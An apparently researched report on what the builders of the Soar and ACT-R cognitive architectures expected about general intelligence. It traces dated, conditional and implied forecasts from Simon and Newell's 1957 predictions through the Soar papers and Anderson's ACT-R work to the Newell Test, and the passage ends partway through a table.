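# When the builders of Soar and ACT-R expected general intelligence: forecasts from the 1980s to the 2000s

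## What Soar and ACT-R are, and what counts as a forecast

Soar and ACT-R are long-running computer systems that model or produce intelligent behaviour. Both are cognitive architectures, meaning the fixed memories, learning mechanisms and decision procedure of a mind or agent, which produce behaviour by using knowledge that a programmer writes or the system learns. Soar's builders began work in the early 1980s and aimed mainly to build general intelligent agents. The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues built ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour in detail. Both groups wanted one system to cover the whole range of thought, so they had more reason than most to consider when a machine might reach general intelligence, but they seldom named a year. General intelligence here means the ability to perform and learn the full range of cognitive tasks.

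The word "architecture" comes from computer hardware. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, start from an ordinary digital computer, whose processor and memory stay the same while different stored programs make it keep inventories or play games. They propose that the mind has a similar fixed part. Behaviour depends on this architecture and on the person's goal, surroundings and knowledge. If the architecture worked perfectly, an observer could predict what people do from their goals and knowledge, and would hardly notice the architecture. Its effects become visible where it falls short, in limits on speed, memory errors and slips of the tongue.

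### One decision in Soar

The running example in the Soar manual has three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. Suppose the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

Soar's working memory holds a description of the situation: where each block is, which blocks are clear (have nothing on top of them), and what the goal is. Its skills are stored in long-term memory as production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action and applies when the condition matches working memory. One rule might propose moving any clear block onto any other clear block. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains that matching rules apply in parallel, and that a rule applies once for every way in which it matches. With three clear blocks, this rule proposes six moves. Other rules may then evaluate the proposals by adding preferences, for example that one move is better than another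 or that a move is unacceptable. When no further rules match, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one move.

If the agent has no rules for judging moves, it has no reason to prefer any of the six proposals. Soar has then reached an impasse, meaning it lacks the knowledge to choose its next step. A tie like this is one kind of impasse. Others arise when no rule proposes anything, or when Soar has chosen an action but has no rules for carrying it out. Faced with a tie, many AI programs would pick at random or stop. Soar instead creates a subgoal, which Laird's recent papers call a substate, to break the tie.

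Soar uses the same decision process inside the subgoal. If the agent has rules that describe what each move does, it can look ahead by trying the moves on an internal copy of the situation. Putting B on C leaves one move to go. If the agent puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B, so it needs four moves to build the tower instead of two. The other four openings also waste at least one move. The subgoal returns a preference for moving B onto C. Soar then makes the original decision and discards the subgoal and its temporary data.

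Soar also learns from the result through a mechanism called chunking, which traces back through the rules that produced the result and collects the facts in the original situation that the result depended on. Those facts become the condition of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In outline, the new rule might be that if three clear blocks stand on the table and the goal is a tower of x on y on z, then moving y onto z is the best move. The next time such a problem comes up, the rule matches in the ordinary cycle, so no tie arises and the agent makes the decision in one step, without the search it needed before.

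Soar's design is appealing for anyone hoping to build general intelligence because, in principle, one small set of mechanisms could turn any problem solving into skill. Soar has no separate planning module, because planning happens whenever an impasse calls for it. Chunking works on every kind of impasse, and according to Laird it can learn rules that propose, evaluate and carry out actions. But a chunk draws only on the knowledge that the subgoal used, so an agent that cannot predict what a move does will not learn which move is best. Each chunk also adds to the rules that Soar must match, and experiments were needed to find out whether the system could keep learning at scale.

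Soar had fewer components in the 1980s than it does now. In 1989, Newell and his co-authors described a single permanent memory, made entirely of production rules, that held both facts and skills. Later versions added separate memories for facts and past episodes, reinforcement learning (learning from reward), and a module for spatial and visual reasoning. Early expectations about Soar therefore concerned a system that worked through rules, impasses and chunking.

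### How ACT-R differs

ACT-R has two long-term memories. Declarative memory holds facts and procedural memory holds production rules, and the rules can see only a fixed set of small buffers, such as one for the current goal and one for the fact most recently retrieved. Every item in declarative memory carries a number, its activation, which rises with how recently and how often the system has used it. Activation stands for the likelihood that the item will be useful again, and it governs which fact comes back when a rule asks for one. Rules carry a number too, their utility. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, points out that ACT-R selects a single rule at a time, partly by utility, where Soar lets many rules apply at once and then selects an action. In models of human behaviour, one such selection takes about 50 milliseconds. On the blocks task, an ACT-R model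 would have no automatic subgoal to fall back on, and with so little room in its buffers it would have to park intermediate results in declarative memory and fetch them back. That is a nuisance for someone building a capable agent. For a psychologist it is much of the point, since people are also short of room, and the numbers let a model produce response times and errors to set beside human data. (The two groups also use one word for different things: a "chunk" in ACT-R is a unit of memory, and in Soar it is a learned rule.)

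### The people

Soar is connected to the beginnings of AI through Allen Newell. In the 1950s he, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the first heuristic programs, which search for solutions by rules of thumb, and Newell and Simon shared the Turing Award in 1975. Newell started Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh with two doctoral students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and the system has been in use since 1983. By 1989 Laird had moved to the University of Michigan and Rosenbloom to the University of Southern California, while Newell stayed in Pittsburgh with posts in computer science and psychology. Newell coined the phrase "unified theory of cognition" for one set of mechanisms that accounts for all of human cognition, and in a 1990 book he proposed Soar as a candidate. Newell died in 1992, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, so anything he said about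 Soar's prospects dates from roughly one decade. Laird continued to lead work on Soar, and Rosenbloom later built another architecture, Sigma.

John Anderson, also at Carnegie Mellon, came to architectures from the study of memory. His theories developed from a 1973 book with Gordon Bower into Act*, published in 1983, and then into ACT-R in the 1990s. In 1989 Newell and his co-authors in the Soar group called Act* the first theory of the cognitive architecture detailed and complete enough to deserve the name. Christian Lebiere joined Anderson in developing ACT-R during the 1990s. Despite the two groups' different aims, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom together published the Common Model of Cognition in 2017, an abstract account of what their architectures share.

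### The forecasts of 1958 and 1965

Newell helped make the best-known early forecasts in AI. Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and he and Newell published it as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The address contains four predictions, each with a ten-year limit.

The first was that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", with the proviso "unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997), a mailing-list message from that October, noted that no major chess organisation had recognised the match as a world championship, though few doubted that Kasparov was the best human player. Simon felt vindicated. According to *Herbert A. Simon*, an obituary by Gobet (2001),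 he was quick to say that thirty years instead of ten was a rather small error. This understated the wait, which was forty years, thirty more than predicted. He was also disappointed, because Deep Blue had won essentially by brute force and he had expected heuristic search to win.

The second prediction was that "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". No computer had done so by 1967. In 1997, the closest match Sullivan could think of was a 1996 proof by software at Argonne National Laboratory, which settled a question about Robbins algebras that had been open for more than sixty years. The software found the proof, but Herbert Robbins had posed the problem.

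The third prediction was that a computer "will write music that will be accepted by critics" as having "considerable aesthetic value". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints extracts in which Simon mentions a computer at the University of Illinois that was already composing, and a "competent judge" who found the results interesting. Forty years later, Sullivan had no example that fulfilled the prediction and asked his readers for one. David Cope's composing programs of the 1980s and 1990s are the usual candidate, but the prediction doesn't specify how many critics have to agree, so it can't be clearly judged right or wrong.

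The fourth was that "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or else "of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the talk. Soar and ACT-R are the kind of theory Simon had in mind, and computer models became influential, but most psychological theories never took this form. Gobet reports that in his last years Simon was disappointed to see this style of psychology lose ground, first to connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units, and then to neuroscience.

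Even the field's most famous optimists set a ten-year deadline only for particular achievements in chess, mathematics, music and psychology. The talk's claim about general intelligence was separate. Simon said the range of problems machines can handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but he dated this only to "a visible future". He also warned that successful heuristic programs were still very few.

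Simon came nearer to dating it a few years later, when he wrote that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a ...". Writers usually quote the line from Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, which puts the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the line to 1960, which would make the deadline 1980. The forecast failed by either date. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level machines at all, because the same passage leaves people with the advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving. That reading seems too kind, because Simon was writing there about comparative advantage, meaning which jobs are best given to people and which to machines. People can keep a comparative advantage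 in a job that a machine is perfectly able to do. The context therefore softens his forecast about employment much more than his forecast about what machines could do.

By the time Soar began, forecasts like these had become embarrassing. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that capture a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott and other senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter". Muehlhauser examined a collection of published forecasts that has only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz, all extrapolated from computer power. None came from the architecture builders. Muehlhauser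 says the collection is far from complete, so this is weak evidence that the builders made no such forecasts, but it does suggest that they did not publicize any widely.

### Three kinds of statement

Few of the remarks give dates, so it matters how much each one commits its author to. A *dated forecast* names a year, a span of years or a probability by a year, as Simon did when he said twenty years. A *conditional forecast* makes the outcome depend on something else happening first, and may or may not add a date. For example, John McCarthy, another founder of AI, said in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, in the proportion of "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and that it would take five to 500 years. That range rules out almost nothing, so the content of his forecast is the condition that the breakthroughs must come first.

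An *implied expectation* is a belief about pace that a reader infers from a goal, plan or budget with no date for general intelligence in it. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Soar's manual, the architecture should "ultimately" support systems that "work on the full range of tasks expected of an intelligent agent". Soar's builders presumably think this is possible, but the passage gives no date, so any decade a reader attaches to it is the reader's own forecast.

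For each such statement, this report records its date, the route by which the author expected the predicted event to come about, any conditions attached, and any other wording that limits the forecast, or hedge. Conditions have their own column because an outsider can later check whether they were met. The route is recorded because the event can come about by a different one, as it did in chess.

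| Statement | Kind | Date | Route | Conditions | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell on chess, 1957 | Dated forecast | Within ten years | Heuristic programs | The rules let a computer compete | None on the date |
| Simon on "any work", 1960 or 1965 | Dated forecast | Within twenty years | Not given in the sentence | None | People keep a comparative advantage in some jobs |
| McCarthy, 1977 | Conditional forecast | Five to 500 years | New concepts, then a large engineering effort | The breakthroughs come first | The width of the range |
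| Soar manual | Implied expectation | None | A single architecture | None | "Ultimately" |

It is harder to record the views of researchers who published no forecast. Muehlhauser observes that the great majority of early AI publications contain no prediction of how fast the field would move, and suggests that those who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write. The same could be true of the people who built Soar and ACT-R. A paper with no date in it may come from someone who expected success within ten years but had learned not to say so, or from someone who thought the question had no answer yet.

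## What Newell and the Soar papers said about general intelligence

Newell once named 1992 as a year by which psychologists might understand the mind, in a paper on experimental psychology that he wrote ten years before Soar existed. In the later papers about building a general system, he and his colleagues described their goal in detail and listed what was missing, but gave no date for reaching it.

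### The "20 questions" paper

Newell (1972) wrote *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, which libraries usually date to 1973, as a commentary on a symposium of psychologists. He admired their experiments but worried that they did not add up to anything. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered, such as the time people take to rotate a shape in their heads, and 24 either-or questions that they argued about, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. He then asked his audience to imagine thirty more years of the same work, with about a hundred new phenomena and forty new either-or questions. He could not convince himself that psychology would have come of age by then.

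His explanation was that one person can do the same task in several ways. Someone who multiplies 17 by 638 in their head may use a different method from the next person, or a different one tomorrow. As long as a theory doesn't specify what decides the order of mental steps, which Newell called the control structure, a critic can always explain a result by some method nobody had considered. He suggested building complete models that perform the task, or studying one complex task such as chess from end to end. He also suggested writing a single program to do many tasks, such as one that takes a standard intelligence test. The only model of the human control structure he knew of was the production system, the kind of rule-based program on which he later built Soar.

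Newell ended the paper by suggesting that psychologists should perhaps simply carry on as they were, and that when they arrived in 1992 "we will have homed in to the essential structure of the mind". In context, this is closer to irony than to a twenty-year forecast. He had spent the whole paper arguing that carrying on would probably not work, he attributed the hopeful view to his "other half", and he picked 1992 because he expected to retire then. The sentence is also about understanding the human mind, which scientists could do without being able to build a machine that does what people do.

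Newell was more optimistic about machines, and thought AI had "the ingredients of accumulation". He thought Terry Winograd's new language program was a real advance on earlier ones and that robots had improved, and he saw newcomers producing programs that did everything their predecessors did and more. This implies that he expected steady progress towards the field's aim, which he described as machines that "do what mind can do". He did not say how long it would take.

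### The Instructable Production System

A few years later Newell tried to build a general system by teaching it. A project on large production systems began at Carnegie Mellon in 1975. Within a year its members had decided that nobody could write thousands of rules by hand and keep track of them, so they would have to instruct the machine. Rychener and Newell (1977), in *An Instructable Production System*, described the aim as "a large, generally intelligent system", reached "by gradual instruction" from a small beginning. They expected it to need several thousand rules and eventually to go beyond the state of the art in AI. They wrote that the large system was "still in the future".

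The work began with a small program called the Kernel, which had about 150 productions. It operated in a simulated workshop with stacks of materials, machines to start and objects to move around. The instructor could watch what the program did and type to it in a simplified language resembling English, but could not look at its rules. In *Problems in Building an Instructable Production System*, Rychener (1977) wrote that instruction could be about anything, including the language itself, possible errors, and how to plan and explore. The program would keep whatever it learned, and if this worked, there would be no obvious limit to what an instructor could add.

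One early lesson shows how much the program still had to learn. The instructor wanted it to look at the top object in a stack, and typed a few sentences telling it to view the location, check whether anything was there, find the top object and view that. The Kernel turned the sentences almost word for word into four productions. When the instructor then asked it to examine the object at a particular location, it soon stopped because nobody had told it how to check whether a stack was empty. Once it had learned that, it needed a lesson on finding the top. It had yet to learn how to compare two objects, rearrange them and work out what the machines did.

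Rychener and Newell recognized that a good pupil must already know a great deal to follow a lesson. But they feared that designing all that knowledge by hand would create "a beast that is uninstructable except along limited dimensions". The program therefore had to grow even its basic abilities from a much smaller kernel, which was hard to get right, and they had already tried "a good dozen kernels". The ingredients still seemed to them "ideally suited" to the job, although "it may not happen quickly". They noted that settling how the system should choose between competing rules had already taken a long time, and that teaching it to draw on distant experience might take a while too. They gave no estimates in months or years.

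The project ended in 1979. John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, who had both worked on it, reported in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) that none of its systems could take general instructions and none grew to a reasonable size. Newell called the project "a first-class failure". It produced a family of programming languages for production systems and a fast method for matching rules, and the frustration with unorganised rules led to Soar.

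This was Newell's second such disappointment. From 1968 to 1974 he had worked on MERLIN, a program meant to understand AI well enough to explain it and answer questions about it, and he regarded that as a failure too. He held back from publishing its ideas because he thought it wrong to write articles about incomplete systems. By the time he, Laird and Rosenbloom started on Soar, he had spent much of the previous decade and a half on ambitious systems that never worked as planned. That experience may have made him slower to announce a date, though he never gave it as a reason.

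### The 1987 paper

In the summer of 1983 the three men decided, as Laird and Rosenbloom recalled, to place their "intellectual bets" on Soar as an architecture for general intelligence. The fullest early statement of the bet is by Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, which they had finished in draft by December 1986. They described the "ultimate goal" of work on cognitive architecture as the foundation for "a system capable of general intelligent behavior". Soar itself was to:

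- work on the full range of tasks, from routine ones to very hard open-ended problems;
- use all the problem-solving methods and representations that those tasks require;
- learn about every aspect of the tasks and of its own performance on them.

The paper said that Soar had achieved this "only in part", and listed what it had done so far. Soar had solved most of the standard AI puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small board. It could find the root of a quadratic equation and do simple syllogisms. Its most serious task was a version of R1, the expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. Soar covered about a quarter of what R1 did, and its builders thought they could extend it to the rest if the effort were worthwhile. They had also built small demonstrations of sentence parsing,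 concept learning and theorem proving, which they had not thought it "profitable" to develop to full scale.

The case for Soar's generality therefore rested on a wide sample of mostly small tasks. That is good evidence that the mechanisms are flexible, but much weaker evidence that a larger version of each program would work. The remaining three quarters of the computer-configuration task probably resembled the first quarter, so the authors' confidence there was reasonable. It was less reasonable for language. Two years later they conceded that their early parser had been "only a limited success" and did not look like the right long-term approach.

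They acknowledged that Soar could not yet make deliberate plans, take on new tasks automatically or invent new ways of representing a task. It could not learn by reading, from instruction or from examples, and it had trouble recovering after learning a rule that was too general. It also did not interact with an external environment. At the end of the paper they added that it could not acquire facts from the outside world or use complex analogies.

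The closest thing to a forecast in the paper concerns this list of missing abilities. Any of them might force a change to the architecture, the authors wrote, "although we expect most of them to be realized without major extension". Later versions of Soar could prove this prediction wrong, but it covers only how much redesign Soar would need, not how long the work would take. They closed by cautioning that until Soar could do all the missing things, there would be "no assurance" that its architecture was complete or stable.

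### The state of Soar in 1989

Four years after the Soar paper, the same three researchers and Robert McCarl published a component-by-component assessment, *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991). The technical-report version (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1989) is dated 8 May 1989, less than two and a half years after the draft of the 1987 paper. By then the group had started work on most of the missing abilities.

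| Missing in the 1987 paper | Progress by 1989 |
|---|---|
| Deliberate planning | A program for designing floor systems made simple plans, followed them and reused them on later problems |
| Taking on new tasks | A language program learned to set up three small reasoning tasks, but a programmer still chose Soar's overall task |
| Other kinds of learning | A robot system learned from outside advice, while work on learning from sets of examples had barely begun |
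| Recovering from rules that are too general | Soar could detect an error and learn another rule that corrected for it |
| Contact with the outside world | Soar used a camera and a robot arm to solve simple blocks problems, with ordinary software doing the low-level vision |

The article does not extrapolate from this progress, which might have suggested that the list would be finished within a few more years. Most of these results were first demonstrations on small problems, and the article repeatedly notes how much remained to be done. The work on robots was "still very much in its infancy", and the language program was "still far from providing a general linguistic capability". Nobody had yet tried to get Soar to work out how its surroundings behave by experimenting on them, or to form scientific theories.

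They also found gaps that the 1987 paper had not listed. Soar had no well-developed way to represent uncertain knowledge, events in time or memories of its own past. It also had no motives of its own. A programmer gave it its main task, but they wrote that a general intelligence "must clearly have grounds" for choosing what to do. Soar made about ten decisions a second on a workstation of the day, fast enough for most of its current tasks but too slow for tasks that needed a lot of search or a very large store of knowledge.

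The article's forecasts with rough dates are all technical. Soar could then hold thousands of productions (rules) before matching them became too slow. Its builders wrote that faster computers, better matching methods and parallel hardware may raise this limit by "several orders of magnitude" within "the next few years". They also expected to solve "in the near future" two problems that limited Soar's ability to react quickly, its raw speed and learned rules that took too long to match. By 1992, according to Laird and Rosenbloom, one Soar system had learned more than 10,000 productions, and for some applications matching did not slow down as the rules accumulated. This supports the optimism about memory, but the growth is well short of several orders of magnitude. A system with a large, fast memory could still be unable to hold a conversation or choose its own goals.

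Rosenbloom and colleagues proposed to reach general intelligence by pushing one architecture as far as it will go. This would take "a long-term commitment by an extensive research group" and a lot of apparently mundane work repeating classic AI results inside the architecture. As the results accumulate, "the system gradually approaches the ultimate goal of general intelligence". Newell had found the same idea of accumulation encouraging about AI in 1972. Rosenbloom and colleagues evidently expected to get closer, but "gradually" is compatible with almost any schedule, and they did not show that a growing collection of separate results would ever amount to general ability. The Instructable Production System was also supposed to grow by accumulation, and it stalled while it was still small.

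### Objections to building everything from a few mechanisms

Soar's builders wanted nearly every intelligent act to use the same few mechanisms. When they needed a new ability, they tried to build it from the existing mechanisms and considered adding another only if that failed. The 1987 expectation that most missing abilities would need no major extension came from this policy, so objections to the policy also apply to the forecast.

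The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had each proposed that minds consist of many specialised parts. Rosenbloom and colleagues acknowledged the engineering case for this, which is that a designer can tune each part for its own narrow job, while a uniform system tends to be weak and inefficient. They replied that knowledge would make up for these weaknesses. Soar could begin by searching slowly for a solution and then become fast as programmers wrote better rules for it or chunking produced them. It had done this in their version of R1, on part of a real industrial task. But this depends on Soar staying fast as it gains rules. If each new rule slows down all later decisions, adding knowledge could make a uniform system worse, and they named access to memory as the main bottleneck.

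Another common objection was that Soar's memory had nothing like the scripts and frames that other AI researchers used to keep related facts together, such as everything a person knows about eating in a restaurant. Soar's builders replied that it could assemble such a structure when needed from pieces held in separate productions, which also let it combine pieces in new ways. They admitted that the system may be unable to tell whether a set of pieces originally belonged together. This may not matter much for general knowledge about restaurants, but it matters a great deal for remembering a particular dinner, because a memory of an event is useful only if its parts come from the same event.

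In the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford teased the Carnegie Mellon group for never having tried production systems on real tasks. That was part of the reason Newell's colleague John McDermott wrote R1. McDermott then became a convert to expert systems and teased the Soar group in turn, and they responded by rebuilding part of R1 in Soar. Rebuilding part of R1 showed that a general architecture could do a specialist's job, but not that one system could do many such jobs at once, since the programs in the 1987 list were separate demonstrations.

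### A theory of the mind and a general machine

Newell's boldest claims in these years were about psychology. He gave the William James Lectures at Harvard in 1987 and published them in 1990 as *Unified Theories of Cognition*. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, his call for unified theories grew out of the "20 questions" paper. He held that psychologists already had enough data, taken together, to pin down a single theory covering a wide range of human behaviour, and that they should therefore start building such theories right away.

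Newell wrote in 1992 that each candidate unified theory should play "Anything you can do, I can do" with its rivals. He compared this to the high jump, where a rising world record raises the height newcomers must clear to compete. John Anderson's Act* had set the first standard, and Newell thought that Soar, although "largely exemplary so far", also qualified. Laird and Rosenbloom thought Soar was "in many ways a weak vessel" for the attempt, since it could hardly interact with its environment at the time. They said Newell was using it to show what a unified theory would look like and to get other people to build their own.

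By 1992, then, Newell thought that at least two candidate unified theories already existed. We can't infer from this when a machine would be able to do whatever a person can, because Soar could be among the best theories of the mind in 1990 and still need a programmer to tell it what to do. A theory qualified as a candidate by explaining results from experiments on people as well as its rivals did, for example how long people take to decide whether a number was in a list they have just seen. A generally intelligent machine has to meet a fixed and much higher standard, which Rosenbloom and colleagues described as "everything required of a general intelligence".

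A reader might confuse the two claims because the builders deliberately pursued both aims with one system. They worked on the assumption that general intelligence is best studied without separating the human kind from the artificial kind, and this had already proved useful once. People get faster at a task according to a power law. If a person's time has halved by the tenth attempt, it will take until about the hundredth to halve again. Newell and Rosenbloom built a model to explain this curve, and the model developed into chunking, which became a working part of Soar. Such transfers show that psychology can help AI, but they do not show how many more parts a general machine needs.

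### The missing date

None of the researchers named a year for a generally capable machine in the parts of these works that discuss aims, limits or future prospects. The works are the "20 questions" paper, the 1977 paper by Rychener and Newell, the 1987 Soar paper, the 1991 analysis, and Laird and Rosenbloom's 1992 retrospective, including the extracts it reprints from Newell's 1990 book. The table lists the statements that come closest to doing so.

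| Statement | Kind | Date | Route | Conditions | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell on the structure of the mind, 1972 | Dated, but about psychology | 1992 | More experiments of the usual kind | None | "Maybe", in a paper that argues the opposite |
| Rychener and Newell, 1977 | Implied expectation | None | Teaching a small system in simplified English | The small system can grow by instruction | "It may not happen quickly" |
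| Laird and colleagues on missing abilities, 1987 | Implied expectation | None | One architecture with few additions | No missing ability forces a redesign | "Most", and "no assurance" of completeness |
| Rosenbloom and colleagues on memory size, 1991 | Dated forecast, but only technical | "The next few years" | Faster machines, better matching, parallel hardware | None | "May" |
| Rosenbloom and colleagues on general intelligence, 1991 | Implied expectation | None | Accumulating results in one architecture | A long commitment by a large group | "Gradually" |

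Newell's remarks about his own career suggest that he did not expect to answer his main question within a few years. In an autobiographical note of 1986, written in the third person, he said that the nature of the mind would occupy him "for the rest of his research life, no doubt". In a lecture in December 1991, his maxims for scientists included "Choose a final project to outlast you". Soar was his final project. The maxim is only weak evidence about timing, since a finished architecture could also remain useful after its inventor died. Still, the two remarks suggest a much longer timescale than the ten-year limits that he and Simon had set in 1957.

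Laird and Rosenbloom were just as careful. Looking back on ten years of Soar shortly after Newell's death, they praised its "remarkable staying power" but wrote that "it still feels too early to predict its eventual fate", meaning whether the architecture would last and succeed. Since they would not forecast that, they were unlikely to offer a year for general intelligence.

### The same goals on the website

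Soar's website still lists the project's goals in almost the same words as the 1987 paper, introducing them with the phrase "We intend ultimately". It repeats the goals of working on the full range of tasks, from the "highly routine" to the "extremely difficult", using the full range of problem-solving methods, and learning about all aspects of a task. The 1987 list had three parts, and this one has five. One addition is the use of different forms of knowledge, which was previously part of another goal. The other is to "interact with the outside world", which the 1987 paper had listed among the missing abilities. The website still gives no date for achieving these goals.

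The stated goal has hardly changed in nearly forty years, which shows how little the original wording committed anyone to. It does not show that the project failed, because a group could make great progress towards "the full range of tasks" without needing to reword the goal.

The website is more informative about the forecast that Soar would need little redesign. Soar's builders write there that they kept the number of mechanisms to a minimum up to the eighth version. They have since "revisited this assumption" and added the extra memories and learning methods in today's Soar. Rosenbloom and colleagues had asked whether the kinds of knowledge that Soar handled poorly, such as memories of past events, would need support from the architecture or could be treated as more data in the existing memory. They called this "the critical question" and thought the early work on doing without such support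 looked promising. The later builders decided that Soar did need a new part, at least for past events.

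## What Anderson and the ACT-R group expected

John Anderson's group said less than Newell's about when a machine would be generally intelligent, mainly because they were not trying to build one. Anderson had decided as an undergraduate that science was the way to understand what makes humans special. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Q&A* with him in 2011, he described ACT as an attempt to simulate how the parts of the human intellect "get together and produce a coherent thought". A complete simulation would be a generally intelligent machine, but a psychologist can make decades of progress by explaining one experiment after another, without asking when such a machine will be built.

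### From ACT* to ACT-R

Anderson published ACT* in 1983 in *The Architecture of Cognition*. He and Christian Lebiere later recalled that ACT*, like Soar, had been meant to explain everything from a few general principles. They dropped this goal because it was getting in the way. They argued that nobody would try to explain breathing and digestion with one set of principles, and that there was no more reason to expect one set to explain hearing and hand movements. ACT-R was therefore given separate modules for different jobs, much as Soar was later given separate memories.

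The 1993 revision, which Anderson presented in *Rules of the Mind*, added the R, for "rational". According to *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), an outsider's account of the theory, Anderson reasoned that evolution had fitted human memory and decision-making closely to the environment. If those processes are close to optimal, a theorist can rule out many mechanisms in advance. This might well speed up the search for the right theory, but it doesn't indicate how long the search will take. In a separate article, Anderson (1993) gave students' faster learning of geometry proofs and computer programming as an example of the practical benefits.

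### Intelligence as many small units

Anderson made his boldest claim about intelligence in *ACT* (1996), where he argued that it consists of nothing more than the "accrual and tuning of many small units of knowledge". The units are facts and production rules. Accrual means gaining more of them, and tuning means adjusting how readily each one comes to mind.

His main example was writing a recursive program, which defines a function in terms of itself. The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. Many people find it mysterious that a programmer can get from examples like this to the general definition factorial(N) = factorial(N − 1) × N. Anderson's simulation reached this definition in small steps. When the goal was to find the recursive relationship, one rule led the program to work out that factorial(5) is 120, that factorial(4) is 24, and that multiplying the second by 5 gives the first.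 About 500 rules of this size were enough to write recursive programs the way people do. Students who learned the skill from Anderson's tutoring software made fewer errors on each rule as they practised it, as one would expect if people learn such skills rule by rule.

ACT-R learns new rules from examples. Suppose it is given an example in which 3x + 7 = 13 becomes 3x = 6. It matches 3x with 3x, searches for a fact that connects 7, 13 and 6, finds 7 + 6 = 13, and builds a rule for making the same change again. Anderson concluded that acquiring competence is "very much a labor-intensive business", since no single step reorganises a large body of knowledge.

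A mind with millions of memories also has to find the right one in time. Anderson noted that expert systems had become slower as they gained knowledge, the same worry that Soar's builders had about learned rules. His solution was the activation that ACT-R attaches to each fact, which for fact *i* is:

*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼᵢ

*B*ᵢ comes from past use of the fact. Each item *j* in the current situation adds its weight *W*ⱼ times the strength of its association with the fact, *S*ⱼᵢ. The total estimates the log odds that the fact is needed now.

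The psychologist Lael Schooler had found that the world has the structure this equation assumes. In the period he studied, the word "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing in a *New York Times* headline on a given day, but a 75% chance if "virus" also appeared, which multiplied the odds by about 160. Schooler then asked people to complete word fragments. As the equation predicts, their speed depended on context and on the time since they had last seen the word.

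### How much work the claim leaves

If Anderson was right, a mind is very large but contains nothing mysterious, and one could try to estimate how much work it would take to build one. He cited estimates that mathematical competence takes thousands of rules and language tens of thousands. Ten programmers who each wrote ten good rules every working day would have 50,000 in two years.

Anderson made no such calculation, and his own work shows why it would be misleading. Nobody had a list of the rules to write, and finding them took a lot of laboratory work even for one type of equation. To find the rules that students use to solve x + 4 + 3 = 13, his group measured how long the students spent on each symbol. The first three symbols took about 400 milliseconds each, and the second plus sign took about 500. In the group's model, an extra rule accounted for the added time on the plus sign, and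 a run of seven rules accounted for the long pause on the last symbol. The numbers that tune each unit also have to come from experience of using it, and the estimates covered only mathematics and language. In the 1970s, Newell's team had already given up on writing thousands of rules by hand.

Alternatively, the system could acquire the units itself. By 1996, vision was the only sense for which the group had worked out how ACT-R might take in knowledge from its surroundings, and even there they assumed that some earlier process had already divided the scene into objects. Anderson did not estimate how fast that ability would improve, which a forecast would have required.

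The claim also went well beyond Anderson's evidence, which came largely from school and laboratory tasks. Reproducing recursive programming with 500 rules does not show that a sense of humour breaks down in the same way. At the end of the paper, Anderson also credited human intelligence to the architecture, particularly its ability to organise behaviour around complex goals, which fits poorly with his statement that small units are all there is. He was contrasting people with other species, and he made no prediction about machines.

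### The Newell Test

In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere assessed how far ACT-R was from being a complete theory of the mind. They took their checklist from Newell, who had published two overlapping lists of 13 requirements for a human cognitive architecture, one in 1980 and the other in his 1990 book. He had spent less than two pages on each.

Anderson and Lebiere worked mainly from the 1980 list and kept ten of its items word for word. They merged the item about realising the mind in a brain with the one about realising it in a physical system. They also rewrote the item on using symbols, because it described a mechanism while the others described abilities. Their version tests whether a theory can combine different pieces of knowledge, which is what Newell thought symbols were for. They called the resulting twelve criteria the Newell Test.

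At first they gave ACT-R letter grades. Reviewers persuaded them to assess a second theory, and they chose classical connectionism, the style of neural network David Rumelhart and James McClelland made famous in 1986. They thought it improper to grade a rival against their own theory, so they rated each result only against the same theory's other results. Each theory received one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst".

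| Criterion | How to judge it | ACT-R | Classical connectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it in principle compute anything, but with lapses like people's? | Better | Mixed |
| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Best | Worse |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does it behave usefully in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does performance change as its knowledge grows? | Mixed | Worse |
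| Dynamic behaviour | Can it cope with a changing, unpredictable environment? | Better | Mixed |
| Knowledge integration | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Mixed | Worse |
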